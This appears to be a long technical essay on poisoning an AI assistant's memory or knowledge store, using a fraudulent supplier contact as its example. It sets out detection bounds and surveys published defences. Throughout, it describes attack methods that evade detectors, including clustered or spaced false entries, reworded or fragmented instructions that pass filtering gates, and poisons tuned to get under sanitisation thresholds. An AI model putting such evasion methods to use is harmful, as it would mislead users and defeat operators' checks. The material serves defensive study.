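Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use this fact to calculate how much a radio transmitter can send without a listener noticing the transmission. TV is awkward to calculate for many observations, so they replace it with relative entropy, KL, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Pinsker's inequality relates the two:

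TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Relative entropy (KL divergence) adds up over independent observations, so the total from n identically distributed observations is n times that from one.

The same steps work for a knowledge store. Suppose each of n entries is independently false with probability e, so that e is the expected poison fraction. The relative entropy per entry is then at most e²χ², and the total is at most ne²χ². This gives

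α + β ≥ 1 − e√(nχ²/2)

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the false entries differ from benign ones. To calculate it, we sort the entries into kinds, square each kind's share of the false entries, and divide by its share of the benign ones. Then we add up the results and subtract 1. If false entries have the same mix of kinds as benign ones, χ² is 0, as in the two-worlds argument. If all the false entries belong to one kind that makes up half of the benign entries, χ² is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If that kind makes up only 1% of the benign entries, χ² is 99.

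With χ² = 1 and about 50 false entries among the company's 10,000, the two error rates add up to at least

1 − 0.005 × √(10,000/2) ≈ 0.65

An alarm with a false alarm rate of 5% can therefore detect this attack at most 40% of the time. In this simple case, the best test is to count the entries of the common kind. The normal count is about 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and the attack raises it by only 25. The false alarm rate and miss rate of the best possible alarm add up to about 0.80, so the bound somewhat overstates how well a detector can do.

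With χ² = 99, the attack is easy to detect because the false entries raise the count of the rare kind to about 150, when it is normally about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The bound is then negative, so it imposes no limit.

### The square-root law

The bound depends on the number of false entries divided by √n, so a larger store lets an attacker plant more false entries under the same bound, though they make up a smaller share of the store. If the company's store grew a hundredfold to a million entries, the attacker could plant 500 false entries instead of 50 with the bound still at 0.65, and the poison fraction would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%.

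This relation is the square-root law of steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking objects such as photographs. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example that an image with four times as many elements can hide only twice as many bits at the same probability of detection. Bash and colleagues found the same growth for radio. If a transmitter tries to send more than on the order of √n bits in n uses of a channel, either it will almost certainly be noticed or the receiver will be unable to read the message reliably.

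The limit applies to everything the detector has observed so far. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) points out that repeating a covert transmission makes detection more likely. If an attacker planted 50 false entries in each of four successive batches of 10,000, the bound would fall from 0.65 for one batch to 0.29 for all 40,000 entries together. CUSUM relies on the same accumulation of evidence.

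Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because some models of steganography let the hidden message grow in proportion to n. The models rest on different assumptions about how a message can realistically be hidden. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender with write access to the object carrying the message can exceed the law's limit even if the detector has an exact model of normal objects.

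If an attacker can reproduce the whole distribution of honest entries, then χ² = 0 in the formula for the store, the square-root limit disappears, and any number of false entries can pass. A false supplier contact comes close to this because it has the same wording and form as a true one.

How well an attacker can hide also depends on the surrounding material. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform image hides a message much less securely than a textured one, and concludes that the law is not usable as it stands. Similarly, an oddly worded entry would stand out in a store that holds only supplier addresses in a fixed format, but not in a store of varied staff conversations.

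### A few false entries around one question

A limit for the whole store can mislead, because the attacker usually wants to change the answers to particular questions. False contacts for the bearings supplier all lie close to questions about that supplier, so a detector can restrict its search to claims near those questions.

Suppose the attacker plants three false contacts. Among all 10,000 entries, the bound on the two error rates is about 0.98, so nothing that examines the whole store with equal weight can detect them. If the detector examines only the 20 entries closest to the question, the false share is 15%, and with χ² = 1 the bound is

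1 − 0.15 × √(20/2) ≈ 0.53

Concentrating the entries therefore makes the attack more visible, but 20 entries are too few for a strong test. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate is at most 52%. If the two groups differ only in the common kind of entry described above, even the best test has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to about 0.74.

The bound is nearly useless for the five entries that the assistant retrieves. With an expected false share of 60%, it is only 0.05, but even the best detector's total error can be much higher. If half of benign entries belong to the kind in question, the best rule is to raise an alarm when at least four of the five entries do. This rule has a false alarm rate of 19% and a miss rate of 26%, which add up to 0.45.

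The value of χ² can also change when the detector examines one neighbourhood instead of the whole store. A new supplier address may be unusual in the store as a whole but ordinary among entries about suppliers. Focusing on a neighbourhood helps the operator because false entries make up a larger share of it, but makes detection harder if those entries resemble their neighbours more closely than they resemble the rest of the store.

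### What coordination does to the bound

The calculation assumes that entries are independent, which coordinated entries are not. Suppose honest notes about supplier contacts are equally likely to arrive in any of 50 weeks. Each false note can look normal by itself. But if an attacker sends three in the same week, a detector that examines timing can use the coincidence, because three independent notes would all arrive in the same week only once in 2,500 times. For this detector, χ² is 0 for each note alone and 2,499 for the group of three.

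The bound for independent entries therefore does not protect a careless group. A careful attacker can coordinate entries to avoid such patterns, for example by spacing them several weeks apart or varying their wording. Coordinated entries can even be more regular than honest ones, which vary by chance, and this may help the attacker evade an alarm that looks only for clusters.

Honest entries are not independent either. When a supplier really changes its contact, several employees may report it in the same week, so the figure of once in 2,500 is much too low for notes about a single change. A detector that assumes independence will overestimate how suspicious honest clusters are, but one that allows for them will also miss some malicious clusters.

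### A bias that more data does not remove

An operator who cannot identify the false entries can still try to calculate results from the store that those entries affect only slightly. Robust statistics studies this problem, usually starting with a contamination model in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from an honest distribution and the remaining share ε can come from any distribution. The attacker may know the method of calculation and choose the second distribution accordingly.

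Suppose the store contains many staff reports on how long the bearings supplier takes to deliver. Honest reports follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 days and a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who controls the average can move it as far as they like with a single report, provided the number in it is large enough. The median, which has half of all reports on either side, is much harder to move:

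| False share of the reports | Greatest shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 days |
| 25% | 2.2 days |
| 40% | 4.8 days |
| 50% | No limit |

If 10% of the reports are false and all of those are very high, the median of the whole set is the value that five-ninths of the honest reports fall below, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. This value is 0.7 days above the honest median, and collecting more reports does not change that gap.

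No other method can guarantee a smaller error. Honest reports might centre on 20 days, with the attacker adding high ones, or on 21.4 days, with the attacker adding low ones. With 10% contamination, the attacker can choose the false reports so that the combined distribution is identical in both cases. A method that gives the same estimate in both must be at least 0.7 days wrong in one of them.

A method's breakdown point is the share of contamination at which its error becomes unlimited. It is zero for the average and one half for the median. For a quantity like this, which could have any value, no sensible estimator can have a breakdown point above one half. An attacker who controls half of the reports can make them match the honest ones in every way except that they centre on 60 days instead of 20, so nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

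A detector for groups of agents has the same limit. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent's contribution to the group's final answer from −1 to 1, and flags an agent if its score differs from the other agents' scores by at least 1.5 on average. Suppose five agents split into two sides, malicious and honest, with one side scoring 1 and the other −1. If two are malicious, each differs from the others by an average of 1.5, and the detector flags both. If three are malicious, their average difference is only 1.0 while the two honest agents reach 1.5, so the detector removes the honest ones.

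The error of many traditional robust estimators also grows with the number of dimensions d in an embedding, in proportion to √d. For an embedding with 768 dimensions, √d is about 28. Newer methods avoid this growth, but they need assumptions about how the honest data are distributed.

### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to clean training data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied defences that remove unusual examples before training a classifier. Most earlier attacks were not designed to get past such defences, which stopped every existing attack tested.

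They tested five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of examples in every class. The filters looked for examples that

- lay far from the centre of their class,
- lay far from the centre along the line joining the two classes,
- fitted a trained model badly,
- departed from the main directions in which the data varied, or
- lay far from their five nearest neighbours.

Koh and colleagues evaded these filters in two ways. They placed poisoned examples close together so that filters measuring the distance to near neighbours would not flag them. For filters that are less sensitive to a few points, they searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the filter's threshold.

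With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The spam filter was trained on emails from the company Enron. One of the three attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the spam filter's error to 17%.

The attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training procedure and the test questions. When the defender used a different training procedure from the one the attacker expected, most filters still failed, but the filter for badly fitted examples reduced the damage significantly. The attacks also did not work on every dataset, since earlier work had proved that simple distance filters were enough to protect this kind of classifier on two image datasets.

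Koh and colleagues doubted that a better model of normal data would solve the problem, because an attacker can skew statistics substantially with data that look entirely plausible. But they did not require the poisoned examples to fool a person, so a human reviewer might have recognised some of them.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) observes that filters for training data rely on the assumption that poison lies far from clean examples, and that stronger attacks exploit this. Other defences are meant to make training less sensitive to poison, for example by combining several models or limiting each example's effect on the result.

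The percentages from these experiments do not apply to a knowledge store, where entries don't change a model's weights. The company's attacker also has an easier task, because it needs to change the answer to only one question, while Koh and colleagues had to worsen a classifier's performance on a whole test set.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who evades an alarm usually has to accept a weaker or slower attack. If the attacker spreads 50 false contacts over 50 suppliers, each neighbourhood of 20 entries contains only one, which raises the bound on the alarm's errors to 0.84. But each false contact then has to compete with the correct one without support from the others. Evading MEMSAD can lower the false entries' retrieval rank, and evading CUSUM can make the attack take longer.

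*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) measured how much rewording an instruction to accept a false statement weakens the attack. In the paper's earlier experiments, which used the instruction's usual recognisable form, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the statement in 94.0% of cases without a defence. Two gates that removed or refused such instructions reduced this to zero. Rewording the instruction lowered the rate without a defence to 48.6% of turns, but the gates then made little difference, with rates of 49.5% and 47.7%.

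Splitting a false claim into harmless-looking fragments also reduced the attack's influence. None of the checks that Giovanny and colleagues tested raised an alarm in 120 sessions with such composite attacks. The model adopted the claim in 19.5% of turns with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. Using more fragments recovered some of the lost influence but required the attacker to get more material in front of the model. Another composite attack, which used forged reasoning, also triggered no alarm, but it never succeeded.

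These constraints on the attacker can protect a store only if they lower the success rate enough that an attack is no longer worthwhile. A fraudster who needs one payment can accept a 20% success rate and try several suppliers. The same rate would be a much bigger setback for an attacker who wants the assistant to give the same false answer every day.

### A theorem about integrity checks

Giovanny and colleagues also state a coverage theorem, which says what kinds of attack certain checks can detect. They study systems that store a conversation's earlier turns and put them back in front of the model each time, and divide attacks into three layers according to what the attacker has to change:

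| Layer | What the attacker changes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The stored history | Compare its digital fingerprint with the one saved earlier |
| Content | Retrieved documents or tool results | Compare their provenance with a list of expected sources |
| Instruction | The current prompt | Filter text that orders the model to accept a claim |

According to the theorem, the first two checks block every attack in their own layer and never flag an untouched session. The theorem covers only attacks that work through a single change to a single component. It assumes that the attacker may know how the system works and may write to at least one component, but doesn't have the system's keys or access to the model's internals. It also assumes that the saved fingerprints, the list of sources and the software that manages them are all trustworthy.

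The storage part is sound under these assumptions. Any change to the history changes its fingerprint, except with negligible probability, and an unchanged history keeps the same one. In the experiments, this check detected all 126 alterations on each of two models and raised no alarms in 600 clean sessions. (The alterations were rarely harmful to begin with. Without a defence, models adopted the false statement in only 0.1–5.6% of turns.)

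The content part is broader than its proof, which covers only fabricated content whose provenance record is missing or inconsistent. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that content from a compromised source would pass. In their test with false passages from *PoisonedRAG*, the checks reduced attack success from seven in ten cases to none because the passages had no provenance record. A false statement on a website that the system normally uses would have a provenance record.

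For the instruction layer, they argue informally that no check outside the model can detect every attack without false alarms. They claim that a detector that doesn't run the model cannot distinguish two differently worded prompts that always produce the same behavior. But a detector that reads the prompts can use the difference in wording. They add that a detector that does run the model exposes itself to the attack. A system can avoid this danger by running the model on a copy of the task without letting its actions take effect, as DriftGuard's replays do.

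The two-worlds argument supports their conclusion better. If a legitimate user and an attacker could send the same instruction through the same channel, no detector that examines only the text and the channel can tell which of them sent it.

Giovanny and colleagues state the theorem's most important limit as "integrity is not truth". When the assistant itself stores the false contact from a fraudulent email, the checks have nothing to detect, because the entry's fingerprint is correct and its provenance record names the email it really came from. The watermark in Gowda's tests likewise had nothing to detect.

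Two small tests used attacks that the storage check does not protect against. One attacker replaced the saved fingerprint along with the history, and the other put the false statement in the current prompt. The check detected neither attack in any of the 20 sessions. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the first attack broke its assumption that fingerprints can be trusted, and the check does not cover the current prompt.

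### What a fair test requires

Testing a detector on a fixed set of old attacks reveals little about how it will perform against an attacker who designs a new one for it. For example, *InceptionRAG* (2026) presents an attack that uses two passages that have no effect separately but lead a model to a false conclusion when it connects them. On questions from Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 72.3% of the time against a defence based on how the model distributes its attention over the retrieved passages, while earlier attacks succeeded at most 16.7% of the time.

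In a fair test, the attacker should know the detector, its threshold and the distribution of its calibration data. The experimenters should fix the threshold before the attack begins and let the attacker optimise against the complete system. They should report the end-to-end attack success rate at a stated false alarm rate.

The test also needs a stated limit on the attacker's resources. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) defines a game in which the attacker may insert up to a fixed share of the retrieved passages and the defender must identify the corrupted set. It excludes attacks that control a majority of those passages as impractical, because many false passages are expensive to place and maintain. This may be true of web search in general, but Li and colleagues obtained a majority for about one in five targeted questions by placing only three passages in the corpus. A useful test would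 vary the attacker's share and include results above one half, where many defences are likely to fail.

The benign cases in the test should be designed as carefully as the attacks. For the company, they should include real changes of contact that several employees report in the same week. If every benign case were an unrelated note, an alarm that rejected every change reported by several employees would look perfect.

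An attack may fail because it was poorly designed, so the experimenters should confirm that it works when the detector is off and that it becomes more successful when the attacker has more entries or the threshold is looser. They should also have several independent teams try to improve it. Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and only under its assumptions.

Even if every attack in a small test fails, the true success rate may be high enough for a persistent attacker to exploit. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. At that success rate, an attacker whose failures don't give them away would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts.

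## What limits the damage from entries that no alarm catches?

An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get a false entry into the store, so the company also needs measures that work without identifying the entry as false. These can keep the entry out of the retrieved results, stop it from triggering a payment by itself, or make it easier to remove later. Most of them also restrict true entries.

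### How useful a poisoned memory remains

Attack success rate is a poor measure of whether a defended memory is still useful, because a memory that never answers anything scores zero. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the accuracy of answers instead. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term conversational memory. For each question, the memory held roughly 250 exchanges between a user and an assistant, and a model wrote three more that asserted the same wrong answer. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the total. They read like ordinary conversation, contained no instructions, and repeated the question's key words, but were not tuned against the retriever.

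The system passed the 15 highest-ranked entries to the model. For every question, these included all three false entries, one of which always ranked first. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, about 35% of its original level. The true evidence usually reached the model too. In another version of the test, the system retrieved it for 99% of the questions, yet accuracy was only 32%.

The memory had a four-stage filter for new entries, ending with an LLM classifier. The best configuration caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in tool results and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words. (The abstract gives 1.5%, but that figure is for the filter without the classifier.) The best configuration also let all 360 false entries through. Karunanidhi argues that a filter could recognise such a false statement only if it already had the correct answer, which would make the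 memory unnecessary. This argument applies to filters that check each entry by itself. Comparing new entries with existing ones can work better, as Gao and colleagues found for single poisoned entries.

### Ranking by provenance

The memory also recorded the channel through which each entry arrived and used it in ranking:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Trust is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool results, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one only when its similarity to the question is higher by more than

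0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The false entries were 0.32 more similar to the question than the true evidence was, so they still outranked it. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, and the false entries' share of the retrieved text fell from 20% to 8.8%.

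Only false entries carried the untrusted label in that test, which made the defence look better than it would in practice. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the corpus. In one, nearly a fifth of the entries were harmless but untrusted, and none of these contained an answer. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because it also removed irrelevant text. The other version had no false entries, but the true evidence came through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the trust term to 4.2% with it, because the system retrieved the evidence for none of the 120 questions. The model usually abstained rather than giving a wrong answer.

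Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight would be usable. The experiments covered only two settings and one embedding model, but the reasoning is plausible. If the weight is large enough to cancel an advantage of 0.32, true evidence from untrusted sources must also outscore trusted entries by at least 0.32, which will rarely happen with ordinary wording. This is a serious problem for the manufacturing company, because a supplier normally announces a new accounts contact by email, and a heavy penalty on outside sources would keep the outdated contact ranked above the new one.

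As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposed but did not build a cap on the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted channels. A 20% cap would have changed nothing in the main test, where false entries made up exactly 20% of the retrieved text. A tighter cap would leave fewer places for untrusted text, but the false entries would probably fill them because they were worded to match the question.

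### Six entries from one origin

Suppose three employees receive a fraudulent email with a new contact address for the bearings supplier, and each tells the assistant. The assistant later sends two invoice queries to the false address, records both, and writes a summary of the supplier's details. The store now has six entries with the false address and one with the correct address, from the signed contract.

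The false contact leads six to one if the assistant counts entries, but only ties if it counts independent origins, because one email supports the false contact and one contract supports the correct one. The assistant can't tell from the tie which address is right, but the false contact no longer appears to have a consensus behind it, and the assistant can report that two sources disagree. If the supplier's website also gives the correct contact, the correct address leads two to one.

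The system has to group entries by origin before it selects the top five, and allow each origin only one place. Otherwise five of the six false entries could fill all the places, and the contract would never count. With this limit, the guarantees for voting on retrieved passages also apply to origins, so the attacker needs enough origins, not just enough entries.

Each entry must record the origins of everything that went into it, because the account that wrote it does not identify where its content came from, and a watermark would show only that the assistant's software had stored it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways untrusted material can lose its "untrusted" label: the agent summarises it in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several untrusted entries agree and are taken as confirmation. Under Louck's rule, a derived entry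 inherits the lowest trust level among its sources, however harmless the text looks.

Inherited labels can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of existing entries are untrusted and each new entry draws on five existing ones at random. About 5% of the new entries then inherit the "untrusted" label. If the next round of entries draws only on that first round, 22% inherit it, and in the round after that 71% do. Real entries draw on related material, so the label would spread less evenly, but a store that labels cautiously and penalises untrusted entries heavily could end up like Karunanidhi's last corpus.

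Counting origins also fails if the attacker controls enough of them. Three false origins outvote two honest ones, and outsiders can create as many email addresses as they want, which is the problem Douceur identified. The company could treat all unverified outside senders as one origin, but then three customers who independently report the same true fact would also count only once.

The problem is worse when the attacker controls a trusted origin. If someone breaks into the supplier's mailbox and announces the new contact from there, the message looks like an update from the best possible source. A rule that prefers the newest statement from the same origin would then replace the correct contact with the false one.

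### Confirmation before a payment

For payment details, the company can require more than the best evidence in the store. In Louck's design, an untrusted entry can inform an answer but cannot by itself determine a consequential action. If the payee comes from such an entry, the assistant may pay only after two independent trusted sources confirm the payee or the user approves that exact payment. The approval works once and becomes void if the payee or amount changes.

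Louck tested the design on eight models and reports that no attack succeeded. Attacks that hide an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. Legitimate tasks worked as before, including those that used outside information once it was confirmed. An automated check of all 3,270 reachable states of a small model found no violation.

The zero is less informative than it looks because the formal check tests the same rule the system enforces, that an action needs the required confirmation. The result therefore depends on correct labels and independent sources. An attacker who controls two trusted sources can pass the check. If each of two sources has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04% if they are independent, but it could be 2% if both copy supplier details from the same mailbox.

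The rule also doesn't apply to the assistant's answers. When an employee asks for the supplier's contact, the assistant may still show the false address along with its origin, and the employee may send the payment. The company would need the same confirmation rule for its staff.

### Trust earned before the attack

Instead of judging each entry, a system can judge its writer. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory for several agents in which every agent has a trust score:

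trust = α / (α + β)

In the evaluation, α starts at 2 and β at 1, so a new agent has a score of 0.67. Good behaviour increases α, while contradictory entries, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing increase β. Once the score falls below 0.3, the agent can no longer write or delete. After 200 simulated operations, honest agents scored about 0.95, while an agent that wrote false content from the start scored 0.05.

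Bhardwaj also simulated an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, so the system would eventually have blocked it. Bhardwaj does not report how many false entries the memory accepted first, but the formula allows a rough estimate. With β still at 1, a score of 0.902 means that α is about 9.2. For the score to fall to 0.249, β must rise by 26.7, or about 0.27 for each of the 100 bad operations. The score reaches 0.3 when β has risen by 20.5, which takes about 77 operations.

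After writing the four false contacts that the company's attacker needs, this agent would still have a score of about 0.82 and could go back to behaving well. Even that score assumes that the system detects every contradiction, and a false contact contradicts nothing if the store has no entry on that supplier yet.

An honest agent that corrects many outdated contacts also loses trust, because its corrections contradict existing entries. Bhardwaj reports that no honest agents were blocked, but in the simulation they were all well behaved. In the company, the assistant writes the entry, so the trust score could penalize the assistant instead of the sender of the fraudulent email.

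### Checks at storage, retrieval and sharing

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied a setting close to the company's. A simulated office assistant reads emails and calendar invitations, and an attacker uses them to plant false information in its memory. On average across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory, and they changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time.

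Their defence, AM-Sentry, has an LLM judge each candidate entry before storage and can also screen entries at retrieval. The storage check has three levels of strictness. The first checks only whether an entry is useful. It stopped few attacks except with Llama 3.1 8B, which also blocked true entries. The strictest scores seven properties, including the source and potential for harm, and then has a second LLM look for signs that the attacker manipulated the first LLM. This level cut the share of poisoned entries stored to an average of 15% with three of the models, but Llama still admitted 77%. Together with the retrieval screen, it brought overall attack success below 12%, or 20% with Llama. For the memory system that Torres and colleagues discuss in detail, the answer accuracy score fell by at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale with most models.

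The middle level shows how such a policy can miss a false contact. It stores an entry if

0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability > 0.4 and type × (1 − origin) < 0.6

where all values lie between 0 and 1. "Type" is 1 for an instruction but only 0.1 for contact details, so the second condition can never exclude a contact. An essential contact from a completely unreliable source scores 0.6 on the first condition and enters the store.

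The strictest level checks whether an entry could redirect communications, but a true change of contact also redirects them. The tests of ordinary use included changed facts, such as extended deadlines, but an average over all such questions could hide frequent rejections of new contacts. Torres and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the defence.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks memory entries in a group of agents when an agent writes an entry, when it retrieves one, when an entry moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. A fixed formula combines eight risk signals, with 44% of the weight on where the entry came from and how it travelled. An entry derived from an untrusted one inherits part of that entry's risk.

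In one test with eight agents, three of them malicious, the full set of checks produced 88.4% task success. Only 0.1% of the honest agents' final outputs failed after the agents retrieved poisoned entries. With the retrieval check alone, task success was 65.0% and the failure rate was 21.6%. In another test, removing the check on what enters shared memory did the most damage, lowering task success from 73.6% to 60.0%.

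But the guard also updates its scores according to whether earlier tasks succeeded, which the experiments determined using reference answers. Without that feedback, task success was 67.7% and the share of outputs that failed after retrieving poison was 16.3%, not much better than checking only at retrieval. The company has no reference answers, and it might learn that an address was false only when the supplier complained about an unpaid invoice.

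Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard lowered task success by at most 1.5 percentage points and raised it by as much as 7.0. It did poorly in one of the ten combinations of model and attack, where 56.1% of outputs still failed after retrieving poison, compared with 32.3% for a filter against injected instructions. These attackers also did not know about the guard.

### Weakening, quarantining and rolling back

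Deleting a suspicious entry is risky because the suspicion may be wrong. The repair method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* lowers the entry's weight in retrieval instead. It repeatedly adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding, scores how well the embedding withstands the noise, and reduces the weight of entries with low scores. Successful use raises the weight again.

On a health-record agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, the method reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 85.0%. MINJA's success rate fell from 90.7% to 1.6%. But the method depends on an anomaly score, and a false contact would score nearly the same as a true one worded similarly.

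The published threshold is only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so it would flag about 21% of honest entries in each round if scores were normally distributed. The method can tolerate this if those entries recover, but under the update rule as written, only entries with a record of successful use recover. An accounts contact that nobody has asked about for a year might fade. Accuracy also depends on the settings. On a question-answering agent, it was 61.2% with the best settings and 32.4% when the method weakened suspicious entries too strongly. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew the scoring could try to make poisoned entries pass it.

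Quarantine keeps an entry in the store but out of use until someone confirms it or a waiting period ends. MAPLE-Guard does this with entries that fail its checks. Waiting helps only if evidence about the entry is likely to arrive before the period ends, so a two-day delay offers little protection if false claims usually take a month to discover.

For stronger protection, the company could keep a fixed snapshot, such as an approved list of supplier contacts that the assistant can read but not change. A fraudulent email could then no longer alter the list through the assistant, but genuine changes would have to wait for a person's approval.

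Snapshots also allow rollback. Suppose the company discovers the false contact after 30 days. If the assistant writes 2,000 entries a day, restoring the snapshot from the day before the attack undoes about 60,000 writes to remove six entries. If the company keeps snapshots for only two weeks, all of them contain the false contact.

Selective rollback removes only the affected entries. Karunanidhi could restore the poisoned memory to its exact clean state because the experiment had recorded the identifier of every injected entry. An operator who knows only the fraudulent email has to trace everything that came from it. Bhardwaj's system would help with this tracing because it records each entry's writer and every later modification.

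In the company's store, deleting the three employees' notes would leave the assistant's two task records and its summary. The assistant could still retrieve the false address from any of them. The two task records also give the impression that the address has worked before. The summary contains true details as well, so the company should rebuild it from its remaining sources, which is possible only if those sources still exist. In stores that continually rewrite their entries, as A-MEM does, there could be far more to trace. (None of this recovers a payment that has already gone out.)

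### What a true change of contact goes through

No study has compared the drawbacks of these measures on the same store. The following table applies each measure to one genuine email, in which the bearings supplier announces its new accounts contact.

| Measure | Effect on the true update |
|---|---|
| Heavy ranking penalty for untrusted channels | In the store, but the assistant keeps giving the old contact |
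| One vote per origin | Counts as one origin against the old contact until another confirms it |
| Confirmation before payment | Available for answers at once, but delayed for payments |
| Trust score per writer | Stored, but may lower the writer's score because it contradicts the old contact |
| AM-Sentry, strictest level | May be rejected and lost |
| Lower retrieval weight | May fade if nobody uses it successfully |
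| Quarantine or an approved list | Delayed until someone confirms it |
| Restoring an old snapshot | Lost if it arrived after the snapshot |

Delaying an update usually does less harm than losing it, because the supplier can still receive mail at the old address for a while, whereas nobody may notice that an update has disappeared. Confirmation is also practical when it covers only a few kinds of claim. If there are 20 true changes of contact for every attack and each phone call to a supplier takes ten minutes, stopping one attack takes three and a half hours of calls. Confirming all 2,000 entries that the assistant writes in a day would take 333 hours.
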